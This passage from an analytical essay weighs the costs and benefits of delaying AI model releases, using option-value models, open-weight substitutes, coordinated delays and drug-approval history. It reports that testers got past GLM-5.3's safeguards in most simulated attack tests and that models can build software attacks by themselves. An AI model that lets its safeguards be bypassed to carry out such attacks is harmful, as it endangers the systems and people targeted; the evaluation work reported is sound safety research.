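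Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger's many duplicates are therefore evidence of untidy records. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports go unanswered, in which case adversaries could soon find them too. Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That could mean that defenders acted first, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

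Glasswing suggests that early access to a powerful model does little for defenders who already have more reports than they can handle. In Commey's terms, early access speeds up the search for flaws without raising μ much, since μ depends on how quickly people can check reports, write patches and install them. To help with this, Anthropic has supported a project that helps open-source maintainers process reports. The nine weeks were probably far more useful to companies with their own engineers.

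In May, Anthropic said it would release a Mythos-class model once it had developed much stronger safeguards. It never made the general release depend on how many flaws maintainers had patched, and most of the open-source patches came after the hold had ended. Much of what the delay achieved may therefore have come from Anthropic's own work on those safeguards.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

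In December 2026, AI companies held back a discovery made with their models and asked everyone else to prepare for it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to resist quantum computers and doesn't share these weaknesses.

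The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of US national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster, ahead of a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials saw no immediate threat, but they wanted operators to move quickly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and because some equipment that agencies buy today may be impossible to secure in future (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant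 encryption for national security systems*).

Publishing an attack is as irreversible as publishing a model's weights, so the same reasoning applies. But here almost all the value of waiting comes from preparation. The companies already know the weaknesses are real and are waiting for people to stop using the affected methods. Defenders don't need the findings to act because post-quantum standards already exist, whereas in Glasswing they needed the model to find the flaws.

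Secrecy still forces organisations to take the urgency on trust. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed but couldn't share details, and told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said there was "no immediate threat". A hospital that reads both statements can't easily tell whether to replace these methods this year or in three years.

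Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to put protections in place, but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Goldwasser also argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same mathematical discoveries, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies.

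The companies agreed in a statement that cites Goldwasser and says they look for weaknesses before releasing a model because finding them early "gives defenders time to act". They are withholding the results of the search but have not announced any pause in it. That answers the objection to slowing research, but not the point about open scrutiny, since outside cryptographers can't check an unpublished attack or look for others like it.

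Goldwasser's point about containment also implies that secrecy has limits. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same, so a third group could plausibly do so too. Suppose a typical organisation takes two years to switch and an adversary takes about a year to repeat the discovery. By Commey's formula, the organisation has only about a one-in-three chance of finishing first, even if the companies never publish. If it could switch in five months, the chance would be about 72 percent.

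Switching doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. Keeping the findings secret can only delay when someone reads those messages, which helps if their contents will matter less by then.

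## How rivals and substitutes cut the value of waiting

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 so that defenders could act before attackers had anything like it. On 28 August the Chinese company Zhipu AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete attacks on software by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Even if Anthropic had never released a model of that class, attackers would have had something close to one in under five months, sooner than the six to 18 months that Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected.

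According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu also hesitated. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published the weights two weeks later. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing model, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests.

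GLM-5.3 is an imperfect substitute for Anthropic's Fable 5. By Zhipu's own figures, it is slightly better at finding flaws but still well behind at exploiting them.

### Adding a substitute to the running example

Let S be the chance that an equivalent model becomes public by the start of the second year, whatever the developer does. If that happens, people get the second year's benefits and harms from the other model, and the year is worth 2 on average. The developer cannot change this by withdrawing its own model, whatever it has learned. Learning is therefore useful only with probability 1 − S.

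As before, L is the chance that a year of testing reveals an existing danger, K is the chance that a year of public use does, and R is the chance that the developer can then withdraw the model. Releasing now is worth 4 + (1 − S) × 6RK and waiting is worth 2 + (1 − S) × 6L, so waiting is better only if

(1 − S) × (L − R × K) > 1/3.

| L | K | R | S | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
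|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Any | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.4 | Wait |
| 1/2 | Any | 0 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.9 | Release now |
| 1 | Any | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 1 | Any | 0 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.8 | Release now |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 3.8 | Release now |

When S is 0.2, a developer should delay publishing weights for a year only if testing would catch at least 42 percent of dangers, up from a third when S is zero. When S is above two thirds, the delay isn't worthwhile even with perfect tests.

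Unlike learning, preparing defences still helps when a substitute appears. In the second row of the table, waiting is worth 4.6 instead of 2.9 if defenders use the year to remove a quarter of the second year's harm, which makes waiting better than releasing now. A developer that expects a substitute within the year should therefore judge a delay mainly by how defenders will use it.

A rival that arrives sooner leaves defenders less time. If defenders need about five months on average, and their chance of finishing in any given month stays constant until they finish, they have a 92 percent chance of finishing within a year but only a 46 percent chance within three months.

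So far everyone gets the substitute at once, but attackers may get one while ordinary users don't, for example by stealing a model. Holding back the model then gives up its benefits without stopping those attackers. Suppose that in the running example they would do a quarter of the harm in each year even if the model were held back. With that unavoidable harm left out of both totals, releasing now and waiting with perfect learning are each worth 8. If the attackers would do half of the harm, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting is still worth 8.

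### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best evidence about substitutes concerns cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

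The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test separate skills. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June, matched February models on these tasks. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulation as a model from the previous November. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

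AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, did not match them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the American testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, it never took full control of a target program, while the best models did so in about half. GLM-5.3, released a month later, leads the open models on the cyber index of the research organisation Epoch AI. It scores as well there as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

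The gap in general capability is smaller. In May, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

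None of these figures measures how long an attacker needs to get a substitute. Commey distinguishes release lag, substitution time and actual attacks, and lists substitution time among the things nobody has measured. A skilled group may get a substitute sooner than the release lag suggests by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or buying access through a middleman. Others will need longer because they lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, or can't get into a target's network. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders.

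The lag is also measured from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer's real lead can be longer. But a weaker open model may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one that refuses to help. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Open models are also cheaper. A long attack simulation that cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek.

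Even a rough estimate of how soon substitutes will arrive shows which delays can be worthwhile. For a developer that would otherwise publish its weights at once, as in the running example, the next table gives the smallest share of dangers that tests must catch during a delay to make it worthwhile. It assumes that an equivalent public model arrives at a constant rate. The second-to-last column uses the rate at which adversaries find substitutes in Commey's main case, and the last column uses the middle of AISI's range.

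| Length of delay | No substitute | Substitute after 1.05 years on average | Substitute after 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 6 months | 11% | 27% | 69% |
| 1 year | 33% | 86% | Impossible |

Three months of testing will usually reveal less than a year of testing would, so the percentages in the first row aren't necessarily easier to reach. But a short delay sacrifices little, and a developer that finds a danger quickly can still prevent several months of harm before the substitute arrives. When substitutes come fast, learning alone can often justify waiting a few months, but not a year.

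### Commey's model of four release policies

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company that can give a new AI system to defenders before anyone else. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for people to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working attack. Giving both sides the same better system therefore doesn't help defenders and can hurt them. Defenders gain when their system is better than the attackers'. The paper assumes that attackers get the new capability only when the company releases it. Commey adds the possibility that they get an equivalent elsewhere.

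Commey compares four policies for a laboratory: keeping a model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start and then publishing the weights with safeguards, publishing the weights with safeguards at once, and publishing them with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for substitutes. In Commey's main case, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43. After a year, the chance of having found one is 61 percent for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders, so restriction has held up the defenders more. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it would add more to what defenders can do, but it might be much more useful to adversaries. In another example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries more because the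 model is five times as useful to them.

A third group, opportunistic attackers, has almost no way to find substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability.

The value of a policy is the benefits minus the harms over all future years, discounted at 35 percent a year, minus a one-time loss that represents the impossibility of recalling published weights. In a simplified version of the model, the advantage of publishing over controlled access is

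G + (A/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ).

Here A is the harm that sophisticated adversaries do each year once they have the capability, ρ is the discount rate, and λ is the rate at which they find substitutes under controlled access. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the discounted share of their harm that controlled access fails to prevent. G is the advantage publishing would have if these adversaries never found a substitute. G is usually negative because it includes the harm from opportunistic attackers and the one-time loss, as well as the benefits of open access.

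The faster adversaries find substitutes, the better publishing looks by comparison. Commey's Proposition 3 gives the rate at which the two policies tie:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρG/A.

Suppose that sophisticated adversaries with permanent access would do harm worth 10 in total (A/ρ), and that G is −6. Then θ is 0.6 and λ* is about 0.53 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If G is −12, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better even if adversaries already have a substitute, because of what everyone else would do with the weights. If G is positive, publishing is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. "Attackers will get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because the choice also depends on G.

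Commey then runs a fuller version, in which harm rises disproportionately as the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities widens. To test how much the ranking of policies depends on the inputs, Commey varies 13 of them at once, using 2,048 combinations within chosen ranges, and counts how often each policy comes out best.

| Policy | Value in the main case | Share won, reference ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
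|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Only the differences between the values in the second column are meaningful. In the main case, the best head start for defenders is 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

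The inputs are illustrative numbers, not estimates from data. The shares count how often a policy is best among the combinations Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in nearly a third of the combinations with wide ranges but only 7.7 percent with narrower ones, so the choice of ranges can make it appear to be best often or rarely.

Within the reference ranges, controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. Going from the slowest to the fastest substitution by adversaries only cuts its share by about half, from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. So in this model, the result depends more on how many unskilled attackers a release would enable than on how soon the skilled ones would catch up.

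The ranking depends just as much on the assumed benefits. In the main case, open weights with safeguards bring 0.26 a year more in general benefits than controlled access does. Over all future years, the difference totals about 0.74, almost twice the one-time loss of 0.38 from publishing the weights. A reader who assumes smaller benefits, or a larger loss from never being able to recall a dangerous model, could reasonably reach the opposite ranking. Commey calls the order of the benefits the model's most consequential structural assumption.

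### What a company gains from releasing or waiting

The developer in the running example counts every benefit and harm as its own. A real company keeps only part of the benefits, as revenue, and bears only part of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost trust.

Suppose the company keeps 30 percent of the benefits, or 3 a year, and bears 5 percent of the harm. A dangerous model then costs it 2 a year, so it still profits from releasing the model. Finding out that the model is dangerous wouldn't change the company's decision, so its quasi-option value is zero, even though society's is 6. If it bears 25 percent of the harm, a dangerous model costs it 10 a year. Releasing now is worth 2 to the company and waiting with perfect learning is worth 2.4, so it waits. In general, it waits only if its share of the harm is more than three quarters of its share of the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman also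 find that companies adopt a new technology at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage.

A company can also wait too long. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription income, its users' dependence on it and the data it collects from them, even if the restriction gives defenders no extra time. A company that keeps these gains and ignores what excluded defenders lose may restrict a model more than society would want.

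Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, show that revenue alone can determine how open a company makes its AI model. In their analysis, one company owns a general model and chooses how open to make it, and another adapts it to a particular use. Opening the model makes adaptation cheaper and improves the owner's reputation, but limits what the owner can charge. In general, the better the model is to begin with, the more its owner prefers to keep it closed, because it sells well without anyone else's improvements. The owner doesn't consider harm to outsiders. A company that keeps the weights of its best model to itself may therefore be doing so for ordinary business reasons.

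The same result helps explain where substitutes come from. Companies with weaker models have the most to gain from openness, and they may have little commercial reason to hold back when a leader does.

A company's delay can also be a real option. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can improve its product in two ways. A "patch", such as a little more training or a lower price, is cheap and easy to reverse. A "pivot" to a new underlying model is expensive and hard to reverse. The company privately observes how well its product is doing and makes no change while this stays between two thresholds. It patches at the lower threshold and pivots at the upper one. It goes publicly silent for a short period around each threshold so that new results don't unsettle customers' expectations when it is deciding.

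Buhai argues that this explains why AI companies go through long quiet spells, runs of small updates and occasional large releases. Buhai proposes tests of the theory but hasn't carried them out. If the theory is right, a quiet spell before a launch is no evidence that a company is weighing the dangers.

The option value in this model also differs from the option value to society. Buhai counts only the value to the company and its customers, and "reversible" means cheap for the company to undo. A small update to an open-weight model would count as a patch because the company can easily replace it with another version, even though nobody can recall the copies.

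### The pressure to release first

Buhai's company has no rivals. The economist Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that competition makes firms invest much sooner. A firm on its own waits until an investment is worth far more than it costs. When several firms could make the same investment, each one's expansion reduces the profits the others are waiting for, so they invest almost as soon as they would break even.

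The same can happen with two AI companies. Suppose each has an equivalent model, and that each would keep 30 percent of the benefits its own customers get and bear 25 percent of the harm they do. A company on its own would wait, as above. With two, whichever releases first keeps all the customers for both years, and they split the market if they move together. A year of waiting reveals for certain whether the models are dangerous. Each company's expected profit is then:

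| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 1.2 | 0 |
| Company releases now | 2 | 1 |

Releasing now is better for the company whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each earns 1 while society gets 4. If both waited, each would earn 1.2 and society would get 8.

A rival can create this pressure without offering attackers a real substitute, because a hosted model with strong safeguards takes customers away but may give attackers very little. A company can then feel forced to release while S, as society should measure it, is still low and waiting is still worthwhile.

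Competition can also make waiting more valuable. If the first release shows everyone whether models of this kind are dangerous, each company would rather let another go first and learn from its experience. This incentive to wait is weaker when early customers are hard to win back, as in the example.

### The case for a coordinated delay

If the two companies could bind themselves to wait, each would be better off by only 0.2. Either could gain 0.8 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than 0.8 to hold.

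Making companies pay for more of the harm can remove the need for a penalty. If each paid for a third of it, releasing alone would be worth about 0.67, less than the 1.2 from waiting together. Each would then wait if it trusted the other to wait, but would still release if it expected the other to release. Letting the companies check on each other may then be enough.

An agreement also has to include the companies that could supply a substitute. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 25 percent chance of publishing an equivalent model by the second year. S, the chance that at least one of them does, is then 0.68, and a developer that waits alone gets 3.9 even with perfect learning, compared with 4 from releasing now. If three of the four also agree to wait, S falls to 0.25 and waiting is worth 6.5. But if the fourth has a 70 percent chance of publishing, learning can't make waiting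 worthwhile, however many others sign.

A waiting period that the US government imposed on every American developer could stop them from racing one another, but it would not bind the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot. Commey notes that American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Zhipu's decision to hold GLM-5.3 back for two weeks shows that a Chinese developer can also see a reason to wait, but so short a delay is little basis for an agreement.

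Buhai warns that companies make their customers worse off when they all go silent at the same time, and recommends staggered quiet periods with a limit on their total length. The warning is about published information, not access to models, but it matters for a joint delay because companies that stop publishing test results while they wait deprive one another and outside researchers of the learning that was supposed to justify the delay.

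Coordination also makes waiting worse for users. When one company holds back alone, its users can often turn to a rival's model, but if every company holds back, users lose the benefits for as long as the delay lasts.

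## What is lost while access is withheld

Users eventually recover some of what they lose in a delay. A lawyer who wants help with a stack of old contracts gets it three months late. But a patient who dies in those three months gains nothing from a later release, and a company whose files attackers have stolen can't undo the theft by patching its systems afterward.

In the running example, a year of delay permanently loses that year's benefits, because the model matters for the same two calendar years whenever the developer releases it. If its two years started on the day of release instead, waiting a year and learning nothing would be worth 4, the same as releasing now. Any chance of catching a danger would then justify the wait. Most real delays fall between these two cases.

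Deaths and break-ins that the model could have prevented count against a delay. If a year of tests would catch half of all dangers, waiting is better than releasing now by only 1 unit. Releasing now is therefore the better choice if defenders would use the model in the first year to stop an attack that would do more than 1 unit of damage.

### Two irreversibilities

Climate economists have argued about this problem for decades. Arrow and Fisher's argument for leaving a forest standing similarly supports cutting emissions early, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild.

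Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the money spent on an environmental policy a sunk cost and the lasting damage it avoids a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Leaving out the sunk cost biases the analysis toward acting early, and leaving out the sunk benefit biases it toward waiting.

Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, uses a small example to show that either acting now or waiting can be the better choice. A country can spend 6 percent of its GDP to cut its emissions from 10 units to 2, and it faces the same choice again in 40 years. By then, half of today's emissions will have left the air, and the country will know whether the gas does serious damage or none, which are equally likely. If it spends nothing now, it can expect to lose 11.5 percent of GDP later, counting both damage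 and the cost of cutting emissions then. If it spends the 6 percent now, it can expect to lose 7 percent later. The country should wait, because spending 6 percent now would reduce its expected later loss by only 4.5 percent of GDP.

If none of today's emissions leave the air, spending now saves nearly 8 percent of GDP, and the country should act at once. If, in addition, cutting emissions costs 8 percent instead of 6, acting now and waiting are almost equal. Pindyck doesn't claim to know which irreversibility is larger for the real climate.

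Withholding a model is like spending money to cut greenhouse gas emissions, because neither the money nor the benefits people went without can be recovered, whatever tests of the model later show. Publishing the model's weights is like emitting the gas, and the share of the gas that stays in the air corresponds to the share of a release that the developer can't take back.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied two competing effects of expecting to learn more. People may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution controls in case the money is wasted. According to Pindyck, Kolstad showed that faster learning is a reason to emit less now if none of the cost of controls is sunk, but can be a reason to emit either less or more if some of it is.

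The case for withholding access depends on how hard the decision is to reverse, as well as on the benefits lost. In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can adopt a policy that permanently ends emissions, while the damage done by each unit of pollution keeps changing unpredictably. The government should wait until that damage is well above the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the policy. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend in the damage and yearly swings of about 20 percent, the threshold is twice that level. A permanent ban on an AI capability should face a similarly high bar, whereas a developer that can end its own delay next week is committing to only a week of lost benefits.

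### When the prospect of learning is a reason for restraint

Expecting to learn more can be a reason to take either a smaller or a larger first step. The economist Larry Epstein worked out in 1980 when each is true, and *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates his condition. It concerns a graph of how much an early step changes the best result someone can get later, plotted against the probability of danger. If the curve always bends downwards, better information is a reason to take a smaller first step, and if it always bends upwards, a reason to take a larger one. If it bends both ways, the answer depends on the case.

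Better information spreads beliefs out without changing their average. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers the average value of a function of those beliefs if its curve bends downwards, and raises it if the curve bends upwards.

In the running example, a model with probability p of being dangerous is worth 10 − 40p a year. A developer that held the model back in the first year can release it in the second if this value is positive, and otherwise keep holding it. A developer that published the weights gets 10 − 40p either way. Publishing early therefore makes no difference to the second year if p is below one quarter, and causes a loss if p is higher. A graph of this effect against p is flat and then falls, so it bends downwards, and learning about p favours restraint. If p is 0.2 and the developer learns nothing, the loss is zero. With perfect learning, p becomes 1 a fifth of the time and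 the loss is then 30, so the average loss is 6, which is the quasi-option value.

Now suppose that the developer can withdraw a released model completely, but that a model it holds back this year will be banned permanently. If it releases early, it gains the second year's value when that is positive, and when it isn't, it can withdraw the model and lose nothing that year. The graph falls and then flattens, so it bends upwards. Perfect learning is again worth 6, but this time it favours release.

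| Can the developer take back a release? | Can it release later if it waits? | Lead of releasing now, no learning | Lead of releasing now, perfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2 | −4 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| No | No | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 10 |

The table assumes that the developer learns as much by withholding the model as by releasing it. Under that assumption, learning is a reason to wait only if the developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to release.

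Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions for telling whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to emit more or less now. One reason, according to Gollier and colleagues, is that past emissions do damage directly as well as limiting later choices. They also doubt that the limit matters much, because it would stop a country only if the country wanted to cut its emissions below zero. A country that had emitted too much would normally just emit less afterwards.

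Gollier and colleagues then ask what happens when people dislike risk. In their model, people use a free product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total use. Scientists will report on the danger before people decide how much more to use. Better science has two opposing effects on how much people use now. They can expect to use the product more wisely later, so they worry less and use more. But their later exposure will also vary more, depending on what the scientists find, so cautious people use less.

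Caution is the better choice only if people's "prudence", which measures how strongly they save when their future becomes less certain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For a common type of preference, this means the coefficient of relative risk aversion must be below 1. At exactly 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of satisfaction whatever they earned before.

In simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, early use fell from 10 with no news to 4 with the most informative news tested, and to below 2 when people also couldn't undo their past use. With a coefficient of 2, better news raised use when people could undo their past use, but could raise or lower it when they couldn't.

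Published estimates of the coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, and Pindyck puts it between 2 and 5 for society as a whole. If Pindyck is right, the prospect of learning more may not by itself be a reason for restraint when harm builds up gradually and people can compensate by cutting back later, as might be the case with AI-written spam. Risk aversion is still a reason to insure against a terrible outcome, whether or not anyone expects to learn more. The result also doesn't overturn the first row of the table, where the developer cares about the average outcome and can only publish the weights or withhold them.

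### How long a model stays useful

A developer pays for a delay once, but what it learns protects people for as long as the model matters. Let T be the model's useful life in years. Releasing now is worth 2T. Waiting a year, with a chance L of catching an existing danger, is worth (T − 1) × (2 + 6L). Waiting is therefore better if

L > 1 / (3(T − 1)).

If a model has a useful life of two years, testers must catch at least a third of dangers to justify waiting a year, as before. If its useful life is five years, one twelfth is enough. If its useful life is less than 16 months, even perfect tests can't justify the wait.

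The smallest L that justifies a wait of w years is w / (3(T − w)). The next table shows this minimum for several values of w.

| Useful life | One-month wait | Three-month wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11% | 100% | Impossible |
| 1 year | 3% | 11% | Impossible |
| 2 years | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 5 years | Under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Companies now replace their models quickly. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after 100 days, and Zhipu replaced GLM-5.2 within three months. If a model mattered for only 100 days, tests would have to catch one in seven dangers to justify a 30-day wait, and all of them to justify a 75-day wait.

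Older models can stay in use after a new version comes out, though. Businesses keep running them, and criminals who have removed the safeguards from open weights may keep using them long after everyone else has moved on. A short useful life is therefore a reason to avoid a long delay, but it doesn't always justify release. Suppose that in the running example the benefits last one year but a dangerous model does harm for two. Publishing the model is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6, so the developer shouldn't publish it now or later.

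People also lose less from each delay when models are replaced quickly, because they can use the previous model while they wait. Suppose a safe older model already gives them 7 of the 10. Releasing the new one adds only 3 a year and still carries the same risk, so it has an expected value of −5 a year. Waiting for perfect tests is worth 2.4. The loss is larger if a company delays every model in the same way, because its users then lose the difference between the newest model and the one they have for as long as the policy lasts.

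### What release makes possible later

Using a model gives people opportunities to build things and develop skills that they wouldn't have otherwise. Investment economists call such opportunities *growth options*. In a reply to a reader of *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) gives an example from medicine. Spending more on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depend on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. Similarly, a hospital that gets a model a year late may also be a year late in training its staff and connecting its records.

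Suppose a year of use would add F to the value of the second year, so that releasing now is worth 4 + F. If tests are perfect, waiting is better only when F is below 4. If tests catch half of the dangers, waiting is better only when F is below 1.

This is an exception to Bernanke's bad news principle, because F exists only if the developer releases early. Attackers also gain skills from early use. If a year of use would add five times F to the later harm from a dangerous model, the two effects cancel out on average.

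Developers can capture part of F without a general release. Researchers with limited access can start on new uses, and hospitals can train staff on an older model, so F is a stronger argument against withholding a model completely than against limited access.

A delay may also never end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a short pause in AI development could turn into a lasting ban. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. A pause can also be extended repeatedly if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

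If a year's delay has a probability H of becoming permanent and tests catch a share L of dangers, waiting is worth (1 − H) × (2 + 6L), compared with 4 for releasing now. If tests catch every danger, releasing now is better when H is above one half, but if they catch only half of dangers, it is better when H is above one fifth.

Bostrom thinks a leading company's voluntary pause is less likely to become permanent than a government's, because the company's pause ends when a rival catches up. The risk of a permanent pause is greater under a tightly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. Rivals therefore make a delay less useful but also less likely to become permanent.

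### What slow drug approval has cost

Regulators have long held back medicines that might be useful or dangerous. In the early 1960s, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide while doctors in Europe were prescribing it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it.

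The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, and he found little sign that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug companies had also become less productive in Britain, though less sharply.

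In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

These studies are good evidence that a cautious regulator can do more harm than it prevents. Officials can easily miss this because the patients who would have lived are hard to identify. The numbers themselves don't transfer to AI, for several reasons:

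- Much of Peltzman's loss came from drugs that never reached the market. Delaying a finished model for three months has no such effect, although a rule that made every release slow and uncertain might discourage companies from developing new models.
- Patients with an untreated disease may have no alternative, whereas AI users can usually fall back on an older model.
- A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. An attacker with open weights harms other people, and nobody can withdraw the weights.
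- Philipson and colleagues could estimate an upper limit on the harm from drugs that turned out to be unsafe. Nobody has a comparable limit for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The drug evidence therefore applies best to hosted models whose possible harms are gradual. For those models, a developer or regulator should estimate the losses from delay as carefully as the danger. The result may depend on the benefits assumed, as in Commey's ranking of release policies.

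### The argument over long delays

The largest estimates of losses from delay concern AI or technology as a whole, not a single model. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that each second's delay in settling the galaxies around our own loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But it concludes that anyone who wants the largest possible total of well-being should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1 percent of the future, and cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth at least as much.

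That conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age during the delay. Bostrom takes this second view in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400. Under that assumption, if the choice is now or never, launching increases average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

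Waiting is better if safety work reduces that chance quickly enough. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

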